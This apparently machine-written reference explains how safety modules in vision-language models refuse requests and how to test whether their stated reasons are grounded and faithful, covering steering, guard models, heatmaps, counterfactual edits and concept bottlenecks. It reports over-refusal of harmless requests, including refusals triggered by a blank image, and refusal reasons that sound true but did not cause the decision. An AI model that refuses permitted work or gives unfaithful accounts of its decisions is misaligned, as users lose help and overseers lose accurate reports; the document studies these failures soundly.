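# Explainable and controllable safety modules in multimodal AI: what makes a safety decision inspectable

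## What is a safety module in a multimodal model, and when is its decision inspectable?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, documents and screenshots, and developers want the model to refuse some of these requests because the image, the text or the two together could lead to harm. A safety module is any component added to such a system to detect risk in an input or an output and change the response. Designers often promise that a module's decisions are explainable, meaning a person can see why the system refused, and controllable, meaning a person can change the outcome. In *PSA-VLM*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024) claimed both for a set of modules they built into LLaVA, an open VLM.

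Suppose a user uploads a painting of a nude and asks whether the picture is a painting. The system refuses to answer, and its log records the label "pornography". This example is based on false refusals that Liu and colleagues found in their own system. Anyone can read the label and see that it is wrong, but no one can tell from the label alone whether the nudity caused the refusal, or whether deleting the label would get the user an answer. Both depend on how the system is built.

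### How an image reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder, a neural network, divides the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called features. A projector converts the features into inputs that the language model can use. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the models described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token. The visual tokens then join the language model's context just as word tokens do, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL. The image and the question form one sequence, and the same layers process both.

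Qwen3-VL also has a less obvious route for image information. Features from three depths of the image encoder pass through separate projectors, and the model adds the results to the hidden states of its first three language layers. A full account of the image's contribution has to include this route.

The order of training matters for safety too. Qwen Team first trained the projector alone, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens. Joint training is now the usual practice, according to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026). That paper returns to the older recipe of training only the projector and finds that 50 million parameters are enough to connect a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model. Under the older recipe, all of the language model's refusal training happens before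 it receives any images. Even current models typically inherit their safety behaviour from the language model, with little training on unsafe images, which are harder to collect than unsafe text, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026).

At every layer, the language model holds a long vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are its internal states. Each state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space along which some property varies. D'Incà and colleagues compute a refusal direction from text alone. They average the states at the last input token over prompts that the model refused, do the same for prompts that it accepted, and subtract one average from the other.

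*d* = (mean state when refusing) − (mean state when accepting)

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the harmfulness of a request, from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that separates harmful from safe content may also have learned only to recognise weapons, a risk that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* To establish a cause, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

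### Four places for a safety decision

The oldest place to put a safety mechanism is in the weights of the model itself. Developers train the finished language model further on unsafe requests until it declines them, so the same weights produce its refusals and all its other answers. If such a model refuses the painting, there is no separate component to examine. Some training schemes, however, make the model write out intermediate verdicts. In the *SafeGRPO* (2025) template, the model describes the image, then tags the image, the text, and their combination in turn as safe or unsafe. If the combination is tagged "unsafe", the model refuses with a short explanation.

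A designer can also add a module inside the model. Liu and colleagues placed a second, safety-specific projector after the vision encoder, along with a classifier that assigns each image a risk type and a risk level. Their design is a concept bottleneck, which means the final decision is supposed to depend on the input only through named concepts. When the classifier flags an image, the system rewrites the user's prompt to include a warning suited to the risk type, and the language model answers the rewritten prompt.

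A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is safe, often with a category and a written reason. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents JudiAct, a guard that chooses among four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. Before choosing, it writes brief notes on what the input establishes, what condition governs the help and how the rules apply. After choosing, it can mark the words and image regions that support the decision. Evidence that a model locates after a decision may document the decision well without having played any part in it.

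The last option is to edit the internal states while the model runs, which researchers call steering. In its basic form, with *d* scaled to length one, steering replaces a state *h* by

*h* + α(*h* · *d*)*d*

where α sets the strength. States that already point towards refusal move further that way, and states that point away from it move further off. D'Incà and colleagues found that the basic form misfires on images: at one layer of Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, it made the model reject 96.4% of safe inputs. The states of safe and unsafe images alike lay along the refusal direction, apparently because they came from images at all. The researchers' remedy was to subtract the average state for randomly coloured pictures before steering.

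A deployed product may combine several of these, and a user who meets a refusal cannot tell which one produced it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by commercially hosted models and had to rule out a filter that the host might have added. As part of this check, they ran one open model both through a commercial host and on their own server, and its refusal rates differed by at most three percentage points.

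### Refusal, over-refusal and joint risk

In a safety refusal, a model withholds help because the request is harmful or unsafe. For example, a model might decline when a user uploads a photograph of a violent act and asks how to carry it out. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes safety refusals from cases where a model declines because the image does not contain the answer.

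Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request, as in the painting example. Li and colleagues measured it in ten VLMs by attaching harmful images to unrelated, harmless questions. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 25.4% of these questions, compared with 2.0% of harmless questions with no image. Across the ten models, refusal rates with the images attached ranged from 3.5% to 41.6%.

Joint risk arises when an image and a text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of a picture of icy ground and a text about running and playing on it, which together call for a warning. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats joint risk as a separate category from cases in which the image or the text is already unsafe.

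Joint risk is hard to test because a model can often score well by using only one input. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) prevents this by combining each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to observe and one to act. Only one of the four combinations is unsafe, and a rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank it first in at most half of the groups. A probe on the model's internal states ranked it first in 95.8% of groups, so those states contain information about the combination. That information may not determine refusal, however. Li and colleagues found that refusal in their ten models depended mainly on the text.

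When a risk is joint, a label on the image alone cannot explain the safety decision. A warning about running on ice, for example, depends on the combination of "ice" and "running". He et al. give the combination its own label. For this label, JudiAct scored 52.74% on a metric that weights rare and common answers equally, compared with 5.97% for its untuned base model. This is a large gain, but JudiAct still gets the label wrong much of the time.

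### Reasons without a switch, and a switch without reasons

Explanation and control are often promised together, but a system can provide one without the other. Steering is the clearest case of control without explanation. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses it to make refusal in vision-language models configurable, so that an operator can choose what the model should decline. Even if this works, the operator can turn refusal up or down without learning what in an image the model responded to.

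The tags in *SafeGRPO*, by contrast, would show a user whose painting the model had tagged "unsafe" at which step the judgement went wrong, with a sentence of explanation. But the template gives the user no way to correct the tag and receive the answer. An engineer with access to the model could overwrite the tag, but would then have to check that the answer follows the new one.

Liu and colleagues aim to make their safety module both explainable and controllable. Their classifier outputs a readable risk type and level, and an operator can turn off the defence against pornography while leaving the others on.

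Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" in different ways. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "interpretability" for internal structures that people can understand directly and "explainability" for accounts produced afterwards with external techniques. A designer who promises an "explainable" module may mean either. The difference matters because an account produced afterwards needs separate evidence that it describes what happened.

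### Plausible, grounded and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible explanations of a language-processing model's output, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached that output. As an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, they describe a text generator that learns from explanations people wrote and produces similar ones, with no guarantee that they match the decision. The written reason in a refusal is a close parallel. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

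Two of their rules apply to safety modules. The first is that people's opinions of an explanation can't test its faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The second is that a design its makers call "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other, because the phrase is only a claim until someone has checked it. Checking remains difficult because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

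When a decision involves an image, a third property of its explanation matters, which is whether it is grounded. An explanation is grounded if its claims about the image and the text are true. For the painting, "The picture shows an unclothed person" is grounded, but an auditor who saw only the log might also believe the ungrounded claim "The picture shows a sexual act." A grounded explanation can still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of written explanations in vision-language tasks, warns against confusing a correct argument for an answer with the model's own reasons for giving it.

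Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmless requests that sound risky and sent each to several models twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. The image was the same every time, so it carried no information about any particular request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the requests without the image and 63% with it. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It hardly changed for a fourth hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three open models showed no such effect. The experiment did not include natural photographs, so the size of the effect for ordinary pictures is unknown.

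They counted refusals and did not study the reasons given for them, but the results have a clear implication for those reasons. Suppose a user attaches a photograph of a medicine cabinet to a harmless question about overdoses, and the model refuses on the ground that the picture shows medicines. If the same model answers the question without a picture but refuses it with a blank one, the medicines were not needed for the refusal. The stated reason is true of the image and would convince most readers, but it does not identify what caused the refusal.

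### A working definition

In what follows, a safety decision counts as inspectable if it meets four conditions:

- a person can read the grounds of the decision;
- the grounds are grounded, that is, true of the image and the text;
- the grounds are faithful, that is, they are what actually produced the decision;
- a person can change them, with a predictable effect on the decision.

This definition is the reference's own, not an established standard. The refusal in the painting example meets the first condition because the log contains a label in plain English. It fails the second because a nude in a painting is not pornography. The log doesn't show whether it meets the third. To test that, someone would have to replace the nude with a landscape, keep the same question, and see whether the system still refuses. To test the fourth, an operator would correct the label and check that the system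 answers this user but still refuses actual pornography. If the system still refuses this user after the correction, something other than the label was enough to cause the refusal.

Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and propose asking how faithful it is for a given model, task and set of inputs. A module could meet the conditions well for pornography, where one label may give the full reason for the decision, and poorly for the icy pavement, where the reason lies in the combination.

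## What counts as an explanation of a refusal driven by an image?

The refusal in the painting example came at the end of a chain of steps, and an explanation can concern any one of them. Six links are worth separating:

1. what the image shows (a painted nude);
2. what the model detects (nudity, though perhaps not that the picture is a painting);
3. the category it assigns ("pornography");
4. the rule it applies (refuse questions about pornographic images);
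5. the decision (refuse);
6. the wording ("I can't help with this image").

The model may have misclassified the painting as a photograph. It may have correctly classified it as a painting but applied a definition of pornography that includes all nudity. Or the operator may have written a rule that blocks every question about a flagged image, however innocent. Each mistake needs a different fix, but the log entry is "pornography" in all three cases.

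The chain is a way of sorting questions and may not match how a model reaches a refusal. A model that learned to refuse through training may never assign a category or apply a rule as a separate step, in which case an explanation that cites a rule would describe a step that didn't happen.

An explanation can also be right about one step and wrong about another. In an example from *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test of written reasoning in multimodal models, a heatmap of the model's attention marked the food items that differed between two pictures, but the model answered that the pictures were identical. A reviewer with only the heatmap would think the model had noticed the difference. The paper treats the case as proof that the model saw the difference and then ignored it, but a heatmap can't establish that, because a model can attend to a region without using what is there.

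### Refused rather than what?

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions are contrastive and have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. People often leave the foil unspoken. The user with the painting wants to know why the system refused rather than answered.

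Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that labels pictures of arthropods. A person asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The person then asks how it detected eight legs, and it highlights them in the picture. When the person asks where the rule that spiders have eight legs came from, it cites its training data. When the person asks why it did not answer "octopus", it replies that it classifies only arthropods. All four questions concern the same label, but answering each one requires information about a different part of the system.

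*Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 argument that a contrastive question (why this rather than that?) is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because one needs to know only how the two cases differ. If a system refuses a question about a painting of a nude but answers the same question about a landscape, "the picture contains a nude" may be a complete reply to the user, with no mention of encoders or training. But the reply depends on the comparison. If the system also answers the question about a marble nude, nudity can't be what separates that case from the refused painting, and the difference might turn out to be skin colour.

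The foil, meaning the alternative a decision is compared with, matters more when a system has several possible actions. The guard model JudiAct can warn as well as refuse, so a user may ask why it refused rather than warned, and citing nudity in the image doesn't explain that choice.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual explanation as one that explores which small change to the input would lead to a different outcome. The distinction blurs when there are only two outcomes, such as refuse and answer. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben doubts that causal explanations have to be contrastive and thinks older theories can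 handle those that are. The same paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI on practical grounds, because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model.

### Five forms of explanation

A user wants to know what to do next, a reviewer has to settle one disputed case, and an auditor looks for patterns across many cases. Each of the five common forms of explanation suits some of these people better than others.

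| Form, applied to the painting | Question it answers | Whom it mainly serves | Test that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label: "pornography" | What kind of risk did the system record? | Auditor | Correct the label and see whether the refusal remains |
| Highlighted region: a bright patch over the figure | Where in the picture was the evidence? | Reviewer | Cover the region, then a random region of equal size, and compare |
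| Policy clause: "no sexually explicit images" | Which rule did the system apply? | Reviewer, or a user who appeals | Check each condition in the clause against the picture; delete the clause and rerun the case |
| Written reason: "The picture shows a sexual act" | What grounds does the system offer? | User | Check the claim; change the fact it cites and rerun the case |
| Counterfactual: "With the figure clothed, the system would have answered" | What change would alter the outcome? | User | Make the change and ask again |

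A written reason can mention every step from the image to the refusal, which makes it the most detailed form of explanation and also the easiest to get wrong. Guard models that write rationales therefore need their own evidence that those rationales are accurate.

A policy clause is easier to check, especially when it is split into conditions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a system from Meta that takes an image and a list of rules and returns a verdict with every rule the image violates. A language model first splits each rule into conditions. A ban on bloody injuries that seem to cause imminent death becomes three: a person or animal is visible, the body has visible bloody injuries, and the injuries seem to cause imminent death. CLUE reports a violation only if all three hold, so a reviewer who can see the conditions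 can dispute a particular one.

For each condition *c*, a VLM answers yes or no, and CLUE computes a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

score(*c*) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Wang and colleagues found that this score can be high for the wrong reason. One model reported that an animal's throat had been slit when the picture showed only blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. To correct for this, CLUE builds a removal test into the judgement. It computes the score again without the image and, if an object detector can locate the central object with enough confidence, once more with that object cut out. It accepts the condition only if the score drops far enough. With the VLM InternVL2-76B, CLUE classified 94.8% of images correctly as safe or unsafe, though this figure doesn't measure how often it cited the right rule. Because CLUE judges the image alone, its clauses can't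 cover joint risk.

### Highlighted regions

A heatmap over a picture is persuasive because anyone can see whether it highlights the nude figure, but agreement with human judgement measures only plausibility. To measure faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the highlighted regions, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) deletes those regions, or inserts them into a baseline picture, and records how the model's score for its answer changes.

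Doubts about heatmaps predate today's VLMs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several heatmap methods on image classifiers. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal when this is done. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

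Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps however much of the network the researchers randomised. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change with a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

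Passing these tests shows that a heatmap depends on the model, not that it marks the cause of a decision. A heatmap that does depend on the model may also fail them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the weight test but omits one of the original similarity scores, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.

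For VLMs, the usual heatmap shows attention, meaning how heavily the model weights each image patch as it produces an answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested such maps on Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly, greyed out the eighth of the picture with the highest attention, and asked again. On questions about text in images, this changed 18.8% of answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region. On GQA, another set of questions about pictures, attention was no better than chance at finding the evidence, as covering the region it marked changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for a random region.

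The paper offers an alternative that needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the thing in question is there. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by that for its column:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ(row) × *p*ⱼ(column)

Covering the brightest cells of this map changed 53.4% of answers on the first set and 22.4% on GQA. When the researchers fed the method a blank picture or a picture from another example, its agreement with the places where the model itself pointed fell to about chance, as it should. They also produced maps from a commercial model, GPT-6-sol, through its API, so an outside auditor could use the method. For the painting, though, the map would show where the model recognises nudity, but not that nudity led to the refusal.

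Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. They hid one small patch of the image at a time, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer shifted, and compared the resulting map with the model's attention map. For Qwen3-VL-8B the correlation was −0.117, so attention tended slightly towards patches that mattered less. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence for a heatmap to show. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for one family of models were slightly positive. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that inspecting a heatmap by eye is not a reliable test, but they do not claim that every VLM explanation fails.

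A sharp attention heatmap is a poor sign that an answer is trustworthy. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models did need some of the information in those patches.

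Some highlighting passes the deletion test easily. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM that has a component for finding relevant image regions. Masking the regions it marked cut accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, whereas masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Highlighting can therefore be faithful, but each system needs its own test. All of these deletion tests used ordinary questions, and a refusal may depend on the image in a different way. The closest evidence on safety is discouraging. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) finds that VLMs pay too little attention to the dangerous part of an image, and that their internal states then separate safe from unsafe requests poorly, especially when both have the same text.

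### Counterfactuals and the trouble with editing pictures

According to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Wachter and colleagues proposed offering counterfactual explanations to people affected by algorithmic decisions. A user who learns that the system would have answered if the figure in the image had been clothed can act on this without knowing anything about the model. But the same paper argues that in deep neural networks the method also produces adversarial examples, which are changes that flip the output without altering anything a person would consider relevant. It may be true that adding faint noise to the image would have changed the decision, but this doesn't explain the refusal to the user.

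The change therefore has to be one that people recognise, such as the removal of an object, and someone has to produce the edited image. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tried this at scale in *SafetyPairs*. They started with unsafe images and written notes on what made them unsafe. GPT-4o wrote a minimal edit for each image, an image-editing model carried it out, and GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of those that remained. This left 1,510 pairs, each with one image that violates a written policy and a near-copy that does not.

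Helbling and colleagues gave eight VLMs the policy and asked them to judge each picture. None got more than 76% right. When a model erred on a pair, it most often called both pictures safe. The next most common error was to call both unsafe. When a model calls both unsafe, the counterfactual "without this object, the system would have allowed the picture" is false, even though the object is what breaks the rule. An explanation can therefore correctly identify what violates the policy but misdescribe how the model made its decision.

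Even a successful edit may change more of the image than intended. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which uses matched pairs to study how safety verdicts form internally, 46 of 60 edited images also differed from their originals outside the intended area. If the verdict changes for such a pair, those unintended differences may have contributed.

### Did the image drive the refusal?

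A tester can check whether the image affected the refusal by removing it or swapping it for a harmless one, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the model still refuses. The tester then restores the image, replaces the text with something neutral, and checks again. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each version needs several runs.

Removing the image and swapping it for another can give different results. Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank picture can trigger a refusal, so a refusal that disappears when the image is removed may have depended on the presence of an image, whatever it showed. Removal can also leave the word "this" in a request such as "Is this safe to touch?" with nothing to refer to, and the model may then ask for clarification, which is not a safety refusal. Swapping avoids both problems because the request still comes with an image.

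Changing one input at a time can mislead too. Miller distinguishes events with several causes that are all necessary from events with several causes that are each sufficient. If a user attaches a pornographic photograph to a written request for pornography, the system may still refuse when a tester replaces either the photograph or the text alone. The tester might conclude that neither mattered, and would have to replace both to discover the mistake.

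Some risks arise only from the combination of an image and an instruction. Suppose a household robot has a VLM as its safety module. Its camera shows either a hot hob or a wooden table, and the owner says either "Put my phone down here" or "Take a photo of this". Only putting the phone on the hob is dangerous, so we need to look at how a module responds to all four combinations. Three imaginary modules might respond as follows.

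| Camera view | Instruction | Module A | Module B | Module C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot hob | Put my phone down here | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Wooden table | Put my phone down here | allow | refuse | allow |
| Hot hob | Take a photo of this | allow | allow | refuse |
| Wooden table | Take a photo of this | allow | allow | allow |

All three modules refuse the dangerous request, and all three could log the same true reason: "The hob would damage the phone." That reason is faithful only for module A, because module B refuses to put the phone down anywhere and module C refuses anything that involves the hob.

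With *r* for the refusal rate in each combination, a single number separates the cases:

*r*(hob, phone) − *r*(table, phone) − *r*(hob, photo) + *r*(table, photo)

The score is 1 for module A and 0 for modules B and C. A module that refused whenever the input contained either the hob or the phone instruction would score −1. For module A, the contrastive explanation depends on the foil. If the foil replaces the hob with the table, the hob explains the refusal. If it replaces the phone instruction with the photo one, the phone does. Both explanations are true, and a user needs both to have the full explanation. *CSR-Bench* (2026) reports that existing safety datasets contain very few joint risks, so ordinary test scores seldom show which kind of module a developer has built.

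### What happened when a robot's judge lost its image

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test on two VLMs that act as safety judges for robots. The benchmark pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require much the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The judge receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. It returns a risk score, a decision to allow or refuse, and a brief reason.

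Recall is the share of unsafe scenes that the judge refuses. The false-positive rate is the share of safe scenes that it refuses, which measures over-refusal. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a judge that can't tell safe scenes from unsafe ones scores zero.

| Judge | Input | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 0.867 | 0.150 | 0.717 |
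| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 1.000 | 0.304 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 0.833 | 0.138 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0.116 |

When given only the image, the smaller judge refused everything, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it could tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. The larger judge missed about three-quarters of the unsafe scenes. When given only the text, both judges separated safe from unsafe scenes almost as well as with both inputs. Adding the image made them refuse less often in both safe and unsafe scenes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the text drives recall and the image improves precision.

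The figures undermine explanations that cite the image. The larger judge refused 91.6% of unsafe scenes without the image, so at most 8.4% of them could have needed it for a refusal. With both inputs, it refused 83.3%, so at least about nine in ten of those refusals would have happened with the text alone. The smaller judge refused every unsafe scene on the text alone, so none of its correct refusals needed the image.

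The judge could have produced the logged reason "Metal utensil near power strip socket implies severe electrical risk" from its text input alone, even though it sounds like a description of the camera image. That input includes the name of the task and sometimes the names of the objects, and one task is to insert a fork into a power strip.

However, the safe and unsafe scenes in each of the benchmark's pairs differ in their instructions as well as their images, so the text alone often reveals the danger. If the instructions were identical, a judge that saw only the text could do no better than chance. The results show how these judges behaved when the text was informative, but not how well they would use the image when the danger comes only from the image and text together.

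The results are also weaker evidence about mistaken refusals. The larger judge refused 13.8% of safe scenes with both inputs and 25.0% with the text alone. These may not be the same scenes, so the image might have caused any particular mistaken refusal. But adding the image turned a refusal into permission in at least 11.2% of safe scenes. For this judge, a reason that cites the image is therefore better supported when it explains why the robot may proceed than when it explains why the robot must stop.

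## How does a safety module built on named concepts work?

The robot judges in *HazardArena* wrote their reasons in free text, but nothing in their design linked those reasons to the decision. A concept bottleneck is meant to create that link by basing the decision only on the named concepts.

### The original design

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea under this name. Their main example grades arthritis of the knee. One network, *g*, takes an X-ray *x* and predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, much smaller network, *f*, receives only those ten numbers and predicts how severe the arthritis is:

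*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Radiologists had recorded the ten findings for the training X-rays, so the researchers could train *g* to match them. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the best bottleneck versions had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the X-ray. The bottleneck reduced accuracy slightly on a second task, identifying bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best version misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

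In return, a doctor can change a finding. For example, if she thinks a reported bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that value, and *f* recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the radiologists' own. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. The same operation produces counterfactual explanations, which describe the model rather than the knee, such as that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not found the joint space too narrow.

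The method works only if each number measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained one version with too little weight on predicting the findings correctly, and giving it the true findings made its grades slightly less accurate. The method also works only if the grade is computed from the findings. A network that predicts the findings and the grade separately from the same features was about as accurate as the bottleneck, but changing one of its findings does not change its grade.

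### From a picture to a warning

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues adapted the bottleneck to VLMs in PSA-VLM, which they built mainly on LLaVA-1.5. The system processes the painting of a nude in these steps.

The image features pass separately through the ordinary projector and the safety projector. The safety projector learns to emphasize the differences among risky images and between risky and clean ones.

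The system then adds 64 "safety tokens" to each of the two sets of features. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers rather than a word, and training adjusts these numbers like any other weights. The tokens contain 524,288 numbers in total. Liu and colleagues count them as "implicit" concepts and call their meaning "incomprehensible". Only the next component produces anything that a person can read.

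That component is the safety head. It uses cross-attention, an operation in which one set of vectors gathers information from another. Here the text embeddings *h*ₜ gather information from the safety features *h*ₛ and their tokens *s*:

*h* = CrossAttention(*h*ₜ, [*s*; *h*ₛ])

Two classifiers then turn the result into probabilities, one for the type of risk and one for its level:

*ŷ*(type) = softmax(*W*(type) *h*)

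*ŷ*(level) = softmax(*W*(level) *h*)

The six types are politics, illegal risk, insults and bullying, fairness, privacy, and misleading content, with a further label for clean pictures. There are three levels of risk. The paper mentions pornography as an example of a type, but its list of warnings and its training data both put pornography under "illegal risk". The training data also puts jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and CAPTCHAs there. An auditor who reads "illegal risk, level 3" in a log therefore can't tell whether the picture was pornographic or a CAPTCHA.

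The head learns from a standard classification loss, summed over the training examples:

*L* = −Σ *y* log *ŷ*

where *y* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the head gives the correct type a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives 0.1, the example adds about 2.3. The level classifier has a loss of the same form.

Training has two stages, the second of which is optional. In the first, the researchers froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the safety parts on about 14,000 examples, minimising the two classification losses plus the usual next-word prediction loss. This took about an hour on four GPUs. In the second, they tuned the language model on about 100,000 examples using only the next-word loss, which has no term for label accuracy. This took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

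People labeled the risky images by hand, sorting them by type and level. They labeled images alone rather than images paired with questions, so the head can learn little about risks that arise from the combination. It may also be unable to take the question into account, because its classifiers use only the attention output at the first text position, where language models commonly put the same start marker in every prompt. If PSA-VLM does this too, a picture of icy ground gets the same label whether the user asks for a description or for a running game to play on it.

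When the system answers a user, it uses the predicted type and level to choose a ready-made warning and adds it to the prompt. The paper writes this step as a product of conditional probabilities, but in the published implementation it amounts to a table lookup. The entry for a clean picture is empty. At level 1, the text warns that the image "may contain" a risk and asks for caution. At level 2, it states that the image does contain the risk and, for most types, allows a refusal. At level 3, it orders the model to refuse and supplies the opening of the refusal, with a blank for the reason. The levels therefore mix doubt, as in "may contain", with severity, as in "serious". A reviewer who finds "level 1" in a record can't tell whether the risk was mild or uncertain.

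PSA-VLM differs from the knee model in this last step. In the knee model, *f* receives only the ten findings, while PSA-VLM's language model receives both the warning and the image features. The image features can therefore also lead to a refusal without going through the label.

### What the scores show

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score answers out of 10 on RTVLM, a benchmark that covers misleading questions, privacy, safety and fairness. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averaged 6.39. The first stage of training raised this to 8.18, and tuning the language model as well raised it to 8.26. The same steps raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average from 6.55 to 8.40 and then 8.46.

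The concepts account for only part of those gains. The same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 8.09 after ordinary fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safety examples, with no named concepts. PSA-VLM also had an advantage on this benchmark because its training data included four-fifths of RTVLM. The ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the tuned 7-billion-parameter system, helps separate the contributions.

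| Safety head | Safety tokens | RTVLM | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| yes | no | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| no | yes | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| yes | yes | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

With neither part, the model already scored 7.59 on RTVLM, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the original LLaVA came from something else, presumably the training examples. On pornographic images, by contrast, the model with neither part scored near the bottom of the scale, and adding only the tokens barely changed the score. Adding only the head, the readable part of the module, raised it to 7.64, but using both lowered it to 6.82. Liu and colleagues call the tokens a "beneficial supplement", which fits the other three columns but not the one for pornography.

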